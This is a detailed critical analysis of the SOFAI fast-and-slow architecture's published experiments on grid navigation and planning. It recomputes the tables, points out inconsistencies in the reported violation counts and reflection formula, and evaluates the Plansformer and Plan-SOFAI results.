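MDFT can be defended as a stand-in for people because it reproduces effects that psychologists have observed in human choices, such as the compromise effect. This is evidence for the model's general form, but it doesn't show that people would take these paths, with these scores and attention weights. Glazier and colleagues listed experiments with human decision-makers as future work, and the "demonstrations" in their title came from a program following the best policy for each grid.

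### The main comparison of 2025

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues ran 500 trajectories on each of ten new grids. SOFAI did best with the fast solver that makes 25 per cent of its moves at random. The table gives averages for that case, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Solver | Time (milliseconds) | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.32 (1.22) | −452.64 (652.03) | 12.15 (15.30) |
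| Slow solver alone | 235.84 (337.64) | −208.07 (436.69) | 11.47 (16.25) |
| SOFAI | 69.55 (186.78) | −121.50 (191.13) | 9.44 (11.93) |

SOFAI took less than a third of the slow solver's time and lost 87 fewer points. It still spent almost all of its time on slow moves. The slow solver takes about 20.6 milliseconds per move, and SOFAI used it for 34 per cent of its 9.44 moves, for a total of about 66 milliseconds. SOFAI therefore saved time almost entirely by calling the slow solver less often.

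SOFAI was also faster than the slow solver alone when it used the other fast solvers, and it earned a higher average reward with all of them except the completely random one, with which it scored −213.22. That score is reasonable for a system whose first proposal is always a random move, and it supports the researchers' claim that the module adapts to the quality of the fast solver.

Every standard deviation in the table except the one for the fast solver's time is larger than its average. Since start and goal are at least two moves apart, no trajectory can score more than 2 points, so the spread must come from a minority of very bad trajectories. The slow solver's average of −208 may not represent a typical run. Medians would help, but the researchers report only means and standard deviations.

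Each solver's 5,000 trajectories aren't independent, because the 500 on each grid share the same goal and penalties, and SOFAI's later trajectories depend on its earlier ones. If all 5,000 were independent, the averages would be fairly precise despite this wide spread. The ten grids are the more relevant sample, but the article doesn't give results for each grid or a statistical test.

### Risk aversion and the violation counts

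Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also counted broken constraints in their test of risk aversion at 0 and 1, which used the same fast solver.

| | Risk aversion 0 | Risk aversion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraints per trajectory | 1.75 (3.25) | 0.94 (2.17) |
| Reward | −201.44 (266.65) | −121.50 (191.13) |
| Share of slow moves | 22% (19) | 34% (32) |

Violations fell by almost half. The researchers call this cognitive control, by analogy with people who take more care when the stakes are high. The designer supplies the stakes as a number, so the result shows that the setting works as intended, but not that SOFAI can recognise a risky situation.

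However, the published violation counts do not fit the rewards. The rewards in the two columns differ by 80 points, but a drop of 0.82 violations accounts for only 41 of them. If both counts were twice as high, the drop would account for 82 points, close to the actual difference.

The same problem appears elsewhere in the article. The number of violations follows from the average reward and the average number of moves:

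violations = (10 − 4 × moves − reward) ÷ 50.

This assumes that every trajectory reached the goal, but the 10 points for reaching it change the result by at most 0.2. The next table applies the formula to the main experiment and to some of the experiments in the article's appendix. "Fast" and "SOFAI" again refer to the fast solver with 25 per cent random moves.

| Run | Published violations | Violations implied by the reward |
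|---|---|---|
| Slow alone, three constrained directions | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Slow alone, four constrained directions | 2.62 | 2.53 |
| Fast alone, three constrained directions | 3.77 | 7.31 |
| SOFAI, three constrained directions | 0.66 | 1.37 |
| SOFAI, four constrained directions | 1.72 | 3.34 |
| SOFAI, main experiment, risk aversion 1 | 0.94 | 1.87 |

The violation counts are about right for the slow solver but about half what they should be for the fast solver and SOFAI, which may be because an equal number of zeros was mixed in with the correct counts. For the completely random fast solver with three constrained directions, the rewards imply an average of 43 violations with a standard deviation of at least 31. Adding an equal number of zeros would roughly produce the published average of 22 and standard deviation of 32. Recording only half of each trajectory's violations would also halve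 the average, but it would reduce the standard deviation to about 16. The added zeros are an inference from the printed numbers, which the public code could confirm.

Risk aversion would still reduce violations by the same proportion after the correction, from about 3.5 to 1.9, because the same correction applies to both columns. The comparisons with the slow solver no longer hold. In the grids with four constrained directions, the printed counts show fewer violations for SOFAI than for the slow solver, 1.72 against 2.62, but the rewards imply that SOFAI had more, about 3.3.

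### Is SOFAI better than the slow solver alone?

SOFAI's researchers say that the combined system beats both of its solvers on the grid task. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) describes the early grid and planning results as an improvement over both symbolic and data-driven solvers. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues claim that SOFAI makes better decisions with fewer resources than either solver alone. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* makes the strongest claim, that SOFAI is better on "all the considered criteria". But in the run that article reports, which uses a fast solver that makes no random moves, the slow solver found shorter paths than SOFAI (11.47 moves against 16.31) and the fast solver was quicker (26 milliseconds against 100). A few lines later in the article, Fabiano and colleagues make the narrower, correct claim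 that SOFAI beats the fast solver on reward and path length, and the slow solver on reward and time.

Even the narrower version does not hold in the ablation experiments, which varied single parts of the system. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tested five fast solvers on two kinds of grid, using three tolerance values, with and without reflection, which gives 60 average results for SOFAI. In 59 of them, the slow solver alone earned a better average reward than SOFAI on the same kind of grid. SOFAI was quicker than the slow solver in 56, and the other four all used the completely random fast solver.

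The following runs use a tolerance of 0.95, as in the main experiment, and no reflection.

| Constrained directions | Solver | Time (milliseconds) | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Slow alone | 63.03 (47.54) | −40.26 (54.48) | 7.11 (4.98) |
| Three | SOFAI, 25% random fast moves | 27.31 (39.38) | −104.10 (92.81) | 11.44 (9.00) |
| Three | SOFAI, no random fast moves | 11.97 (23.42) | −38.42 (59.74) | 8.81 (11.70) |
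| Four | Slow alone | 101.44 (169.59) | −157.71 (403.54) | 10.36 (16.88) |
| Four | SOFAI, 25% random fast moves | 28.42 (83.68) | −210.63 (331.71) | 13.40 (17.58) |
| Four | SOFAI, no random fast moves | 34.24 (94.08) | −216.38 (374.74) | 44.31 (71.31) |

SOFAI's best result is in the third row, where it matched the slow solver's reward in a fifth of the time. This is also the only case out of 60 in which its average reward was higher than the slow solver's, and the difference was less than 2 points. With four constrained directions, the same version of SOFAI lost points for an unusual reason: it took more than four times as many moves as the slow solver. It broke only about one constraint per trajectory, by the formula above, compared with the slow solver's two and a half. The extra moves were probably due to the fast solver getting caught in loops and the module not switching to the slow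 solver often enough.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues use these runs to study tolerance and reflection and do not discuss the comparison with the slow solver. But in the last three rows, the ranking of the two systems is the reverse of that in the main experiment, even though the number of constrained directions is the same.

Risk aversion is one likely reason, since the main comparison appears to have used a value of 1 and the ablation runs a lower one. The ablation results look like those at a risk aversion of 0. In the ablation with 25 per cent random fast moves, SOFAI scored −210.63 and used the slow solver for 21 per cent of its moves. In the risk-aversion test, it scored −201.44 at a value of 0 and used the slow solver for 22 per cent. With risk aversion at 0, SOFAI would have had almost no lead in the main experiment either, because the slow solver scored −208.07 there.

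The random choice of grids probably explains why the slow solver itself did 50 points better in the ablation runs than in the main experiment, though risk aversion cannot. Some grids have no path free of penalties. If three neighbouring directions are constrained, such as up-left, up and up-right, no combination of the other moves leads upwards. To reach a goal above it, SOFAI then has to break a constraint or wait to slip upwards by chance. Random selection puts three neighbours together in 14 per cent of sets of three constrained directions and 46 per cent of sets of four. The goal lies on the blocked side in about half of those grids. Ten grids with four constrained directions would therefore include about two with the goal blocked, and ten with three would usually include none or one. One more or one fewer could shift the averages considerably, which is another reason for caution about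 results from ten grids.

SOFAI consistently saves time across these runs. In most of the runs with a reasonably good fast solver, it took between about a fifth and a half as long as the slow solver. The experiments ran on different computers (a 2017 laptop for the main one, a newer and faster model for the ablation), but each comparison with the slow solver was on the same machine. Whether SOFAI also makes better decisions depends on the settings and the grids. A run at risk aversion 1 on the ablation grids would separate their effects, but the article does not include one.

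### What the tolerance changes

The tolerance sets how far below average a trajectory can fall before the module may call the slow solver. It matters much more for some fast solvers than for others. The table covers three constrained directions, again without reflection. Each entry gives the average reward and the share of moves made by the slow solver.

| Tolerance | All fast moves random | 25% random | None random |
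|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2,346.90 (7% slow) | −137.40 (13% slow) | −41.39 (11% slow) |
| 0.95 | −429.75 (37% slow) | −104.10 (25% slow) | −38.42 (15% slow) |
| 1 | −415.18 (38% slow) | −95.99 (27% slow) | −40.58 (16% slow) |

The tolerance hardly matters for a fast solver with no random moves. For one with 25 per cent random moves, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.95 gains 33 points and increases the time from 15 to 27 milliseconds. Raising it further to 1 adds little to either. With four constrained directions, going from 0.95 to 1 brings no improvement for this solver.

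Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues correctly report that lowering the tolerance saves time and produces worse paths. But in the same passage, they advise designers with plenty of computing power to lower it so that the system consults the slow solver more. Their own tables show that the system would then consult the slow solver less.

The top left entry is the most serious failure in the grid experiments. With a completely random fast solver and a tolerance of 0.5, SOFAI scored −2,346.90, hardly better than the −2,452.34 of random moves alone, although a slow solver that averages −40.26 was available throughout. This probably happens because the module compares each trajectory with the average of SOFAI's own earlier ones. If nearly all of those were terrible, a new trajectory has to be far worse still to trigger the slow solver at such a loose tolerance. Low trust in the fast solver could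 also trigger it, but hardly ever does when risk aversion is close to 0. At a tolerance of 0.95, even slightly below-average trajectories trigger the slow solver, and its moves raise the average that later trajectories are compared with. SOFAI then recovers most of the loss, but its score of −429.75 is still far below the slow solver's, and it takes slightly longer than the slow solver alone.

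## How the system moves from slow to fast with experience

Two processes, learning and reflection, change how SOFAI uses its two solvers over time. Learning stores both solvers' moves, and reflection re-solves some past trajectories with the slow solver alone. On the grid, learning shifts moves from the slow solver to the fast one, and reflection shifts some of them back. All the evidence comes from the grid, because the planning version uses neither process.

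### Learning from the slow solver's moves

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes the learning step in most detail. Each time a trajectory reaches the goal, the module records, for each cell in the trajectory, the move made, any penalty, the cell where the move ended, how long the move took to choose and which solver chose it. The fast solver needs no retraining because it consults these records at every move. For SOFAI-v2, *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* adds an episodic memory of past cases.

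Suppose the fast solver has tried only one move from a cell, and the trajectories that followed averaged −150 points. The slow solver then makes a different move there, and the rest of the trajectory scores −40. On the next visit, the fast solver will propose the slow solver's move because its average score is higher. If the −40 was lucky, later attempts will lower that average.

The 2022 experiment offers some direct evidence of this. Ganapini and colleagues tracked the average reward per move for each solver inside SOFAI. The fast solver's moves were very poor at first and improved a great deal, but never matched the slow solver's, which stayed steady. A fast solver working alone kept producing long, poor paths. The researchers attribute the difference to the slow solver's moves in SOFAI's records. This is plausible, but the average covers only the fast moves that the module accepted, so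 some of the improvement may come from the module getting better at screening moves.

### When the fast solver takes over

In the 2022 version, the fast solver began to make more moves than the slow one after about 450 of the 1,000 trajectories. That version had no reflection, so learning was enough to cause the shift. The quick check's threshold of 200 past moves per cell probably delayed it.

The 2025 rule has no such count. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tracked each of the five fast solvers across 500 trajectories and averaged over ten grids. The result depended on how random the fast solver was.

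| Random fast moves | What happened over 500 trajectories |
|---|---|
| 100% | The slow solver made most moves throughout, and its share rose after about 250 trajectories |
| 75% and 50% | The fast solver's share rose but did not overtake the slow solver's |
| 25% | The fast solver took the lead almost immediately |
| 0% | The fast solver took a lasting lead after about 150 trajectories |

The researchers summarise this as a shift from mostly slow to mostly fast solving. Only the version with no random moves clearly fits that description. With 25 per cent random moves, the setting that gave SOFAI its best reward, it had hardly any slow phase.

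The paper explains that the handover to the fast solver comes later at zero randomness because a fast solver with no random moves gets trapped in loops. Reflection detects the poor trajectories and pushes the module towards the slow solver. During the first 150 trajectories, the module's use of the two solvers swung back and forth as successive rounds of reflection took effect.

The ablation runs support only part of this account. With four constrained directions and a tolerance of 0.95, reflection raised the slow solver's share from 11 to 21 per cent when the fast solver had zero randomness, a larger increase than with any other fast solver. But with reflection on, the module used the slow solver less at zero randomness than at 25 per cent in all six combinations of grid type and tolerance, whereas the main experiment showed the opposite. The two sets of runs probably used different risk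 aversions, which may explain the difference.

### How reflection works

In the reported grid run, reflection runs after every 25 trajectories and covers the most recent 20 per cent. For each of these trajectories with a fast-solver move, the module keeps the path up to the first such move and lets the slow solver finish from there. It then compares the two versions.

The pseudo-code of 2025 gives each trajectory a score, which is its reward multiplied by its length. The module combines the scores into one number:

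reflection = Σ (old score − new score) ÷ Σ |old score − new score|.

The result lies between −1 and 1. The decision rule subtracts it from the slow solver's expected cost, so a positive value makes slow solving more likely. *Communications of the ACM* describes a simpler version that compares rewards without multiplying by length and scales the result to between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means the slow solver did better.

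Multiplying the reward by the path's length penalises long paths twice, because each move already takes 4 points off the reward. With no broken constraints, a seven-move path has a reward of −18 and a score of −126, while a 50-move path has a reward of −190 and a score of −9,500. One loop can therefore outweigh many good trajectories. For example, SOFAI might find the seven-move path four times and get caught in the 50-move loop once, while the slow solver each time takes nine moves and scores −234. SOFAI would be better in four cases out of five, but the reflection term would favour the slow solver with a size of 0.91, almost the maximum.

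This may be useful if the designer mainly wants to prevent loops, but it also makes the term a poor guide to which solver usually does better. Because the term is divided by the total difference, it has the same size whether the slow solver is better by one point in every case or by a thousand.

Reflection takes computing time that the published figures appear to leave out. With three constrained directions, a tolerance of 0.95 and 25 per cent random fast moves, SOFAI with reflection averaged 37 milliseconds per trajectory. Slow moves account for about 35 of those, which leaves about 2 for everything else. If the module re-solved five trajectories in every 25, the extra work would add as much as 13 milliseconds per trajectory. The total would then be about 50, still less than the slow solver's 63.

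The description could also mean that the module re-solves the last 20 per cent of all trajectories stored so far, which would take more time. Each round would be larger than the one before, with up to 1,050 re-solved trajectories for 500 real ones. That would add up to 130 milliseconds per trajectory and cancel out the time saved, unless reflection can run while the system is idle.

### The sign of the reflection term

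The formula in the typeset article contradicts the explanation printed with it. Scores are almost always negative, and a higher score means a better trajectory. If the old score is −476 and the slow solver's new score is −126, the difference is −350 and the reflection term is −1. Subtracting −1 makes a call to the slow solver less likely, even though that solver has just done better. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues write that the term is positive in this case and makes a slow call more likely.

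Swapping the two scores would fix the formula. The formula would also work as printed if the program stored penalties as positive numbers, so that a higher score meant a worse trajectory. The same lines contain a smaller error, since the sums run over all the trajectories although the module has re-solved only the most recent ones.

The ablation results suggest that the program uses the correct sign. The slow solver alone earned a better average reward than SOFAI in nearly all of those runs, so reflection should usually have favoured it. The printed sign would have reduced use of the slow solver, but turning reflection on raised that solver's share in 29 of the 30 settings and left it unchanged in the other. The line that computes the term in the public code would show which sign the program uses.

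In one setting, the slow solver's share rose from 25 to 38 per cent. A correction of at most 1 would be unlikely to cause a rise this large if the gain were measured in raw reward points, so the program probably normalises the gain first, as the *Communications of the ACM* article describes.

### What reflection changed in the tests

With reflection, running time rose in all 30 settings in the tables of Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues. Running time is one of their metrics, so the tables do not support their statement that reflection brought "consistent improvements across all evaluation metrics". The average reward improved in 23 settings and got worse in seven, five of which used a fast solver that made no random moves.

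The table below gives four of the 30 pairs, all at a tolerance of 0.95. The first number in each entry is without reflection and the second is with it.

| Constrained directions | Random fast moves | Slow moves | Time (milliseconds) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 100% | 37% → 42% | 64.54 → 69.57 | −429.75 → −397.60 |
| Three | 25% | 25% → 38% | 27.31 → 37.31 | −104.10 → −94.00 |
| Three | 0% | 15% → 24% | 11.97 → 18.96 | −38.42 → −44.29 |
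| Four | 0% | 11% → 21% | 34.24 → 57.17 | −216.38 → −210.71 |

With most fast solvers, reflection raised reward modestly but took more time. In the third row, it lowered reward and still took more time. SOFAI already matched the slow solver's reward there, so extra slow moves could improve little. The slow solver found shorter paths, 7.11 moves against 8.81, and the score rewards short paths twice. Reflection could therefore keep favouring the slow solver without any advantage in reward. The differences in reward are small compared with the spread between trajectories, so the pattern across settings matters more than any single comparison.

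Reflection did not help in the case where it should have helped most. With three constrained directions, a completely random fast solver and a tolerance of 0.5, SOFAI averaged −2,346.90 without reflection and −2,381.86 with it. The slow solver's share stayed at 7 per cent. The slow solver should have done far better on almost every re-solved trajectory, which would put the reflection term close to its maximum.

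The term had no effect, probably because it is used only in the final comparison, which the module seldom reaches when the tolerance is this loose. If reflection could also adjust the tolerance or the risk aversion, it would have a way to correct this failure.

### When the slow solver is wrong

Reflection uses the slow solver's trajectories for comparison without treating them as correct, since the grid's rewards and penalties determine which trajectory is better. If the slow solver chooses badly and loses points, the reflection term counts against it, at least in the version that allows negative values. In the version scaled from 0 to 1, the term can stop favouring the slow solver but cannot push the module away from it.

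This protects SOFAI only against mistakes that show up in the comparison. Suppose the slow solver's precomputed scores make a good shortcut look bad. The slow solver avoids the shortcut, the fast solver has no record of it, and both versions of each trajectory take a longer route. Reflection then finds little difference between them and doesn't flag the mistake. A fast solver that sometimes moves at random may discover the shortcut and store it, but one that never does experiments only in cells that SOFAI has never visited.

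Changes in the grid could cause similar trouble. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues note that slow solvers are the only part of the architecture that does not need updating over time, because they reason about the problem at hand. The grid's slow solver does not fit this description well, because its Q-learning scores would be out of date if a penalty moved to another cell halfway through. The fast solver's averages would adjust only gradually, and reflection would compare two solvers both working from old information.

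A rule that is missing from the rewards is even harder to recover. Either solver could break it without losing points, the system would store the moves that broke it as successes, and reflection would have no basis for preferring a trajectory that followed it.

### Skill learning, adaptability and cognitive control

The 2025 grid study presents skill learning, adaptability and cognitive control as three "emerging behaviors" that resemble human abilities. Rossi (2024) had already listed all three in the abstract of an invited talk. Each label is based on a particular measurement, and a further test could show more in each case.

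The researchers measured skill learning by the fast solver's share of the moves over time. On each grid, the start, goal and penalties stay the same, so the fast solver only has to store good moves for one journey. It starts again with an empty record on a new grid, unlike a person who has learned to read and can then read a new text.

A stronger test would switch off the slow solver after several hundred trajectories and let the fast solver continue with SOFAI's records. If the fast solver then did much better than one that had run alone for the same number of trajectories, it would clearly have learned from the slow solver's experience. Moving the start cell would then show how far the benefit extends beyond the practised route.

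The evidence that SOFAI adapts is that it performed reasonably well with fast solvers of very different quality. In the main experiment, its average reward ranged from −121 to −213, while the fast solvers alone ranged from −453 to −3,245. SOFAI's running time with the completely random fast solver implies that the slow solver made roughly four-fifths of the moves. This result is substantial, but it depends on the settings. In all 12 ablation settings with a completely random fast solver, that solver made more than half of the moves, and over 90 per cent at a tolerance of 0.5.

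Each fast solver also kept the same level of randomness for the whole run. Replacing a good fast solver with a poor one halfway through would test whether the module detects a change in ability. The 2025 rule might respond slowly, because a long record of successes would outweigh recent failures.

The evidence for cognitive control in SOFAI comes from the test with risk aversion set to 0 and 1. Psychologists use the term for suppressing an automatic response when it is likely to be wrong. A test closer to this meaning would let the fast solver build up a habit, penalize the habitual move in some trajectories, and signal the danger in advance. SOFAI would then have to raise its own risk aversion when the signal appeared and lower it again afterwards.

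## Planning with fast and slow planners

Plan-SOFAI, the planning version of SOFAI, can examine a complete plan before any action is carried out, whereas in the grid task SOFAI commits to each move before the rest of the path is determined.

### Problems about blocks and problems about beliefs

Classical planning problems, such as those in Blocksworld, have one agent, a fully known starting state and actions with predictable effects. *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Block 4 sits on block 2, which sits on block 3, and block 1 is on the table by itself. The goal is one tower with blocks 4, 1, 2 and 3, from top to bottom. A robot arm can hold one block at a time, so the shortest plan has six actions: lift block 4, put it on the table, lift block 1, put it on block 2, lift block 4 again and put it on block 1.

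Multi-agent epistemic planning also accounts for what several agents know and believe, including what they believe about each other. In the test problem Coin in the Box, a locked box holds a coin, and nobody knows which side is up. Suppose Anna has the key and Ben is watching her. If the only goal is for Anna to find out, she can open the box and look. If the goal also requires that Ben not learn that she knows, she has to distract him first, even though the distraction changes nothing about the coin or the box.

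A planner for epistemic problems has to track what every agent considers possible and what each agent thinks the others consider possible. It usually represents this as a Kripke structure, a network of possible worlds with links between those that an agent cannot tell apart. Plan-SOFAI's slow planner is EFP 2.0 for these problems and Fast Downward for classical ones. EFP 2.0 tests a statement about beliefs by exploring every path of a certain length through the network, so each test takes a lot of computation, according to *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020). No general procedure can decide whether an epistemic problem has a solution, so a planner can search until time runs out for a plan that doesn't exist.

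### One choice for a whole plan

Choosing once per problem gives the metacognitive module better evidence. A checker such as the plan validator can test the complete answer, so the module does not have to estimate the answer's quality from past rewards. The time check also makes more sense than in the grid, because it compares the time the slow planner needs for a whole plan with the time left for the whole problem.

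The two planners can't split a problem between them, so if the fast plan has one bad action in the middle, the slow planner starts again from the beginning. The model of self also accumulates experience slowly, because each planning problem adds one record, whereas a grid trajectory adds one for every move.

### Reusing an old plan

In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano and colleagues built two fast solvers that find the most similar problem in memory and return its plan unchanged. The similarity score serves as the solver's confidence. They compare only the initial state and the goals, because all the stored problems come from the same domain.

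One solver uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of facts two problems share divided by the number that appear in either. The other writes each problem as a string and uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

An old plan can fail even when the similarity score is high. For example, a stored problem might be identical to the four-block problem above except that block 4 starts on the table. The two share 11 of 14 facts, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.79. The stored plan begins by lifting block 1 and putting it on block 2. In the new problem, block 4 is on block 2, so the second action is impossible.

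Unlike the 2025 planning version, these solvers do draw on a growing memory. Every solved problem becomes available for reuse, whichever planner solved it.

### Plansformer and its 90 per cent

Plansformer writes a new plan for each problem. Pallagani and colleagues started from CodeT5, a language model for computer code, because planning problems have a strict syntax similar to that of programs. For each of four domains, they generated 18,000 problems and solved them with Fast Downward. They trained a separate copy of the model on 14,400 of these and tested it on the other 3,600.

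In Blocksworld problems with two to five blocks, 90 per cent of Plansformer's plans were valid, and Fabiano and colleagues quote this figure for Plansformer in general. The rate was 84 per cent across all four domains and 77 per cent in Driverlog, where drivers move packages by truck. On another team's problems, which name the objects differently, it was 66 per cent. That is still far better than GPT-3's 0.6 per cent on the same problems, but the names would not affect a conventional planner.

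Fast Downward averaged 10.28 seconds per problem in these tests, so generating the 18,000 training plans for each domain would take about 51 hours at that speed. Plansformer takes only 0.06 seconds per problem and makes up that time after about 18,000 new problems. Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues note in *Plansformer Tool* that this speed requires a graphics processor. They present the model as a complement to conventional planners because it does not guarantee correct plans.

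Plansformer's confidence is the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote. This average is a weak signal that a plan is valid, because one wrong action can ruin a plan. If a plan has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.1, the confidence is still 0.96. Fabiano and colleagues do not report how often high-confidence plans are valid.

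Plansformer handles only classical problems. Its input can be at most 512 tokens long, and epistemic problems exceed this limit.

### The rule of 2023

The 2023 procedure follows the two-check design of the grid version, with five settings.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable correctness | 0.5 | The share of goals that a fast plan must reach |
| Experience with the domain | 20 | Solved problems needed before the module relies on confidence |
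| Experience with the fast solver | 20 | Fast plans needed before past errors count against the solver |
| Risk aversion | 0.6 | How much confidence a fast plan needs, and how readily the module calls the slow planner |
| Exploration | 0.1 | How often the module tries a fast plan that it would otherwise question |

Fabiano and colleagues set out the procedure in three algorithms. The first makes the choice, the second tries to adopt the fast plan, and the third runs the slow planner. Together they work as follows:

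1. The fast solver produces a plan and a confidence. If memory holds fewer than 20 solved problems from this domain, the module goes straight to step 3.
2. The module multiplies the confidence by the average share of goals that earlier fast plans reached. It leaves out this discount until memory holds 20 fast plans. If the result is at least 0.6, the module tries to adopt the plan: the checker counts the goals, and a plan that reaches at least half of them is final. If the plan reaches fewer, the module calls the slow planner.
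3. If the result is below 0.6, the module estimates the problem's difficulty from features such as the number of agents and possible actions. It looks up the average time for problems of that difficulty and divides it by the time left. If this expected cost is above 1, it tries to adopt the fast plan, as in step 2.
4. With a probability of (1 − 0.6) × 0.1, or 4 per cent, it tries to adopt the fast plan anyway.
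5. Otherwise, the checker counts the goals. If the plan reaches fewer than half, the module calls the slow planner.
6. If the plan reaches at least half, the module calls the slow planner only if 1 − 0.4 × expected cost is greater than the share of goals reached multiplied by the past average.

A slow plan that arrives in time replaces the fast one and counts as fully correct. When the slow planner runs out of time, the module uses the fast plan if step 6 found it acceptable, and otherwise gives up.

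Every fast plan must go through the checker before it is accepted, but the module tests confidence first, and this order can produce odd results. Suppose earlier fast plans reached 80 per cent of their goals on average. A plan with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.64 in step 2, so the module accepts it even if it reaches only half the goals and the slow planner could finish in a second. A plan with a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.56 and goes on to the later steps. Even if it reaches every goal, step 6 calls the slow planner whenever the expected cost is below 0.5. The module then discounts a result that the checker has just confirmed, and the slow planner can at most produce a shorter plan.

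The past average also leaves out the fast solver's rejected plans because memory, as Fabiano and colleagues describe it, stores a problem only once SOFAI has found a solution. The average can then never fall below 0.5, however often the checker rejects the solver's plans.

### What half the goals can mean

Counting goals is a crude way to measure progress. Pallagani and colleagues list five goals for the four-block problem: block 1 on block 2, block 2 on block 3, block 3 on the table, block 4 on block 1, and nothing on block 4. Three of these are already true at the start, so an empty plan would score 0.6 and count as acceptable.

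A plan can also score higher without bringing the tower any closer to completion. If the arm moves block 4 directly onto block 1, four of the five goals are true and the plan scores 0.8. But block 1 still has to go onto block 2, so the arm must first take block 4 off. The shortest way to finish still takes six actions, as many as at the start.

Partial plans make more sense when the goals are independent, as when delivering several packages. Fabiano and colleagues argue that a partial plan can be more useful than none, and note that some of their test problems have no plan that reaches every goal. Designers who need complete plans can set acceptable correctness to 1. The published 2023 results use 0.5, so a problem counts as "solved" if the final plan reaches at least half of its goals.

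### The 2023 results

The classical test used 700 Blocksworld problems with 4 to 13 blocks. Each problem had a 60-second limit, and the memory already held 25 solved problems. The "Mix" version used the answer from the fast solver with the highest score, while a control version picked a past plan at random.

| | Fast Downward alone | Jaccard | Plansformer | Mix | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
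| Solved, at least half the goals | 586 | 593 | 671 | 671 | 587 |
| Complete plans, at most | 586 | 520 | 582 | 596 | 540 |
| Average correctness | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average time (seconds) | 12.3 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 12.2 |
| Fast plans used | 0 | 151 | 626 | 624 | 68 |

The second row is not in the preprint but can be calculated from its other figures. Each solved problem adds at least 0.5 to the total correctness and each unsolved one adds nothing, so the number of complete plans is at most twice the total correctness minus the number of problems solved. For Jaccard, this limit is 2 × 556.5 − 593 = 520, allowing for rounding.

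By this stricter count, the Jaccard version did worse than Fast Downward alone, with at least 66 fewer complete plans. The Plansformer version had slightly fewer at best, and Mix may have had up to ten more. Partial plans therefore account for most, and perhaps all, of the gain of 85 solved problems for Plansformer and Mix. That gain is 15 per cent, although the preprint gives 19.

Plansformer was also slow in this experiment. Excluding problems that timed out, its version took about 17 seconds per problem, compared with about 3 for Fast Downward. The experiments ran on a laptop, which probably explains much of the difference from 0.06 seconds. Fabiano and colleagues say Mix had the lowest average solving time among their classical versions, but their table contradicts this.

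The epistemic test used 240 Coin in the Box problems, with a 90-second limit and a memory that started empty. In this test, Mix combines the two retrieval solvers.

| | EFP 2.0 alone | Jaccard | Levenshtein | Mix | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, at least half the goals | 149 | 222 | 207 | 197 | 181 |
| Average correctness | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average time (seconds) | 42.7 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
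| Fast plans used | 0 | 86 | 74 | 115 | 69 |

Jaccard retrieval solved 73 more problems than EFP 2.0 and cut the average time by two-thirds. Nearly all the time saved came from avoiding runs that would have used the full 90 seconds. Random retrieval also solved 32 more problems than EFP 2.0, so much of the improvement comes from accepting any retrieved plan that happens to reach half the goals. At most 169 of the Jaccard version's 222 plans were complete. The correctness printed for Levenshtein must be a mistake, because solving 207 of 240 problems cannot give an average above 0.86.

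Mix did worse than either of its parts in this test. The researchers suggest that it used fast plans too often, so the slow planner added fewer good plans to the memory that both solvers depend on. In the classical test, Plansformer did not depend on this memory, and combining it with retrieval did not cause this problem.

### Complete plans only

The planning results in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* supersede most of these figures. The 2025 version keeps only fast plans that reach every goal and no longer uses confidence. The researchers tested it on 100 problems from each of six classical domains, again with a limit of 60 seconds. They added a second slow planner, LPG, which uses local search and doesn't aim for the shortest plan. The table shows averages over the six domains.

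| Planner | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.21 |
| Fast Downward alone | 76.2% | 76.2% | 17.07 |
| LPG alone | 100% | 45.5% | 0.66 |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 84.3% | 81.0% | 8.72 |
| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76.2% | 2.44 |

With Fast Downward as the slow planner, the combination found more valid plans than either planner alone and took half as long as Fast Downward. In Blocksworld, it solved 83 of the 100 problems, far more than either planner did alone.

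Briefcaseworld was much harder. Plansformer solved 23 of the 100 problems, Fast Downward 6 and the combination 23, so adding the slow planner did not increase the number solved. The combination's average time of 27.73 seconds suggests that the time check was useful, because the average would have been above 46 seconds if all 77 failures had used the full minute. About 33 of them must have ended early, presumably because the module expected Fast Downward to run out of time.

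LPG alone solved every problem in two-thirds of a second, so a designer who needs only a valid plan has no use for SOFAI on these benchmarks. SOFAI with LPG takes 1.8 seconds longer than LPG alone, but more of its plans are as short as possible. These shorter plans come from Plansformer, which learned from Fast Downward's optimal plans in the original study. The article calls SOFAI with LPG the most effective model in both problems solved and optimality, but LPG alone solved just as many problems, and SOFAI with Fast Downward produced more optimal plans. SOFAI was also no faster than Plansformer, although the article says it was.

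Plansformer fell well below its 90 per cent in some domains. Its share of valid plans was 98 or 99 per cent in three domains, but 68 per cent in Blocksworld, 38 per cent in the Tower of Hanoi and 23 per cent in Briefcaseworld. A checker makes this unevenness tolerable, since the module can reject bad plans without predicting where they will occur. *R-PlanGPT*, by Tummolo, Chiari and colleagues, similarly combines a language-model planner, a validator and LPG.

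### Robots that plan their movements

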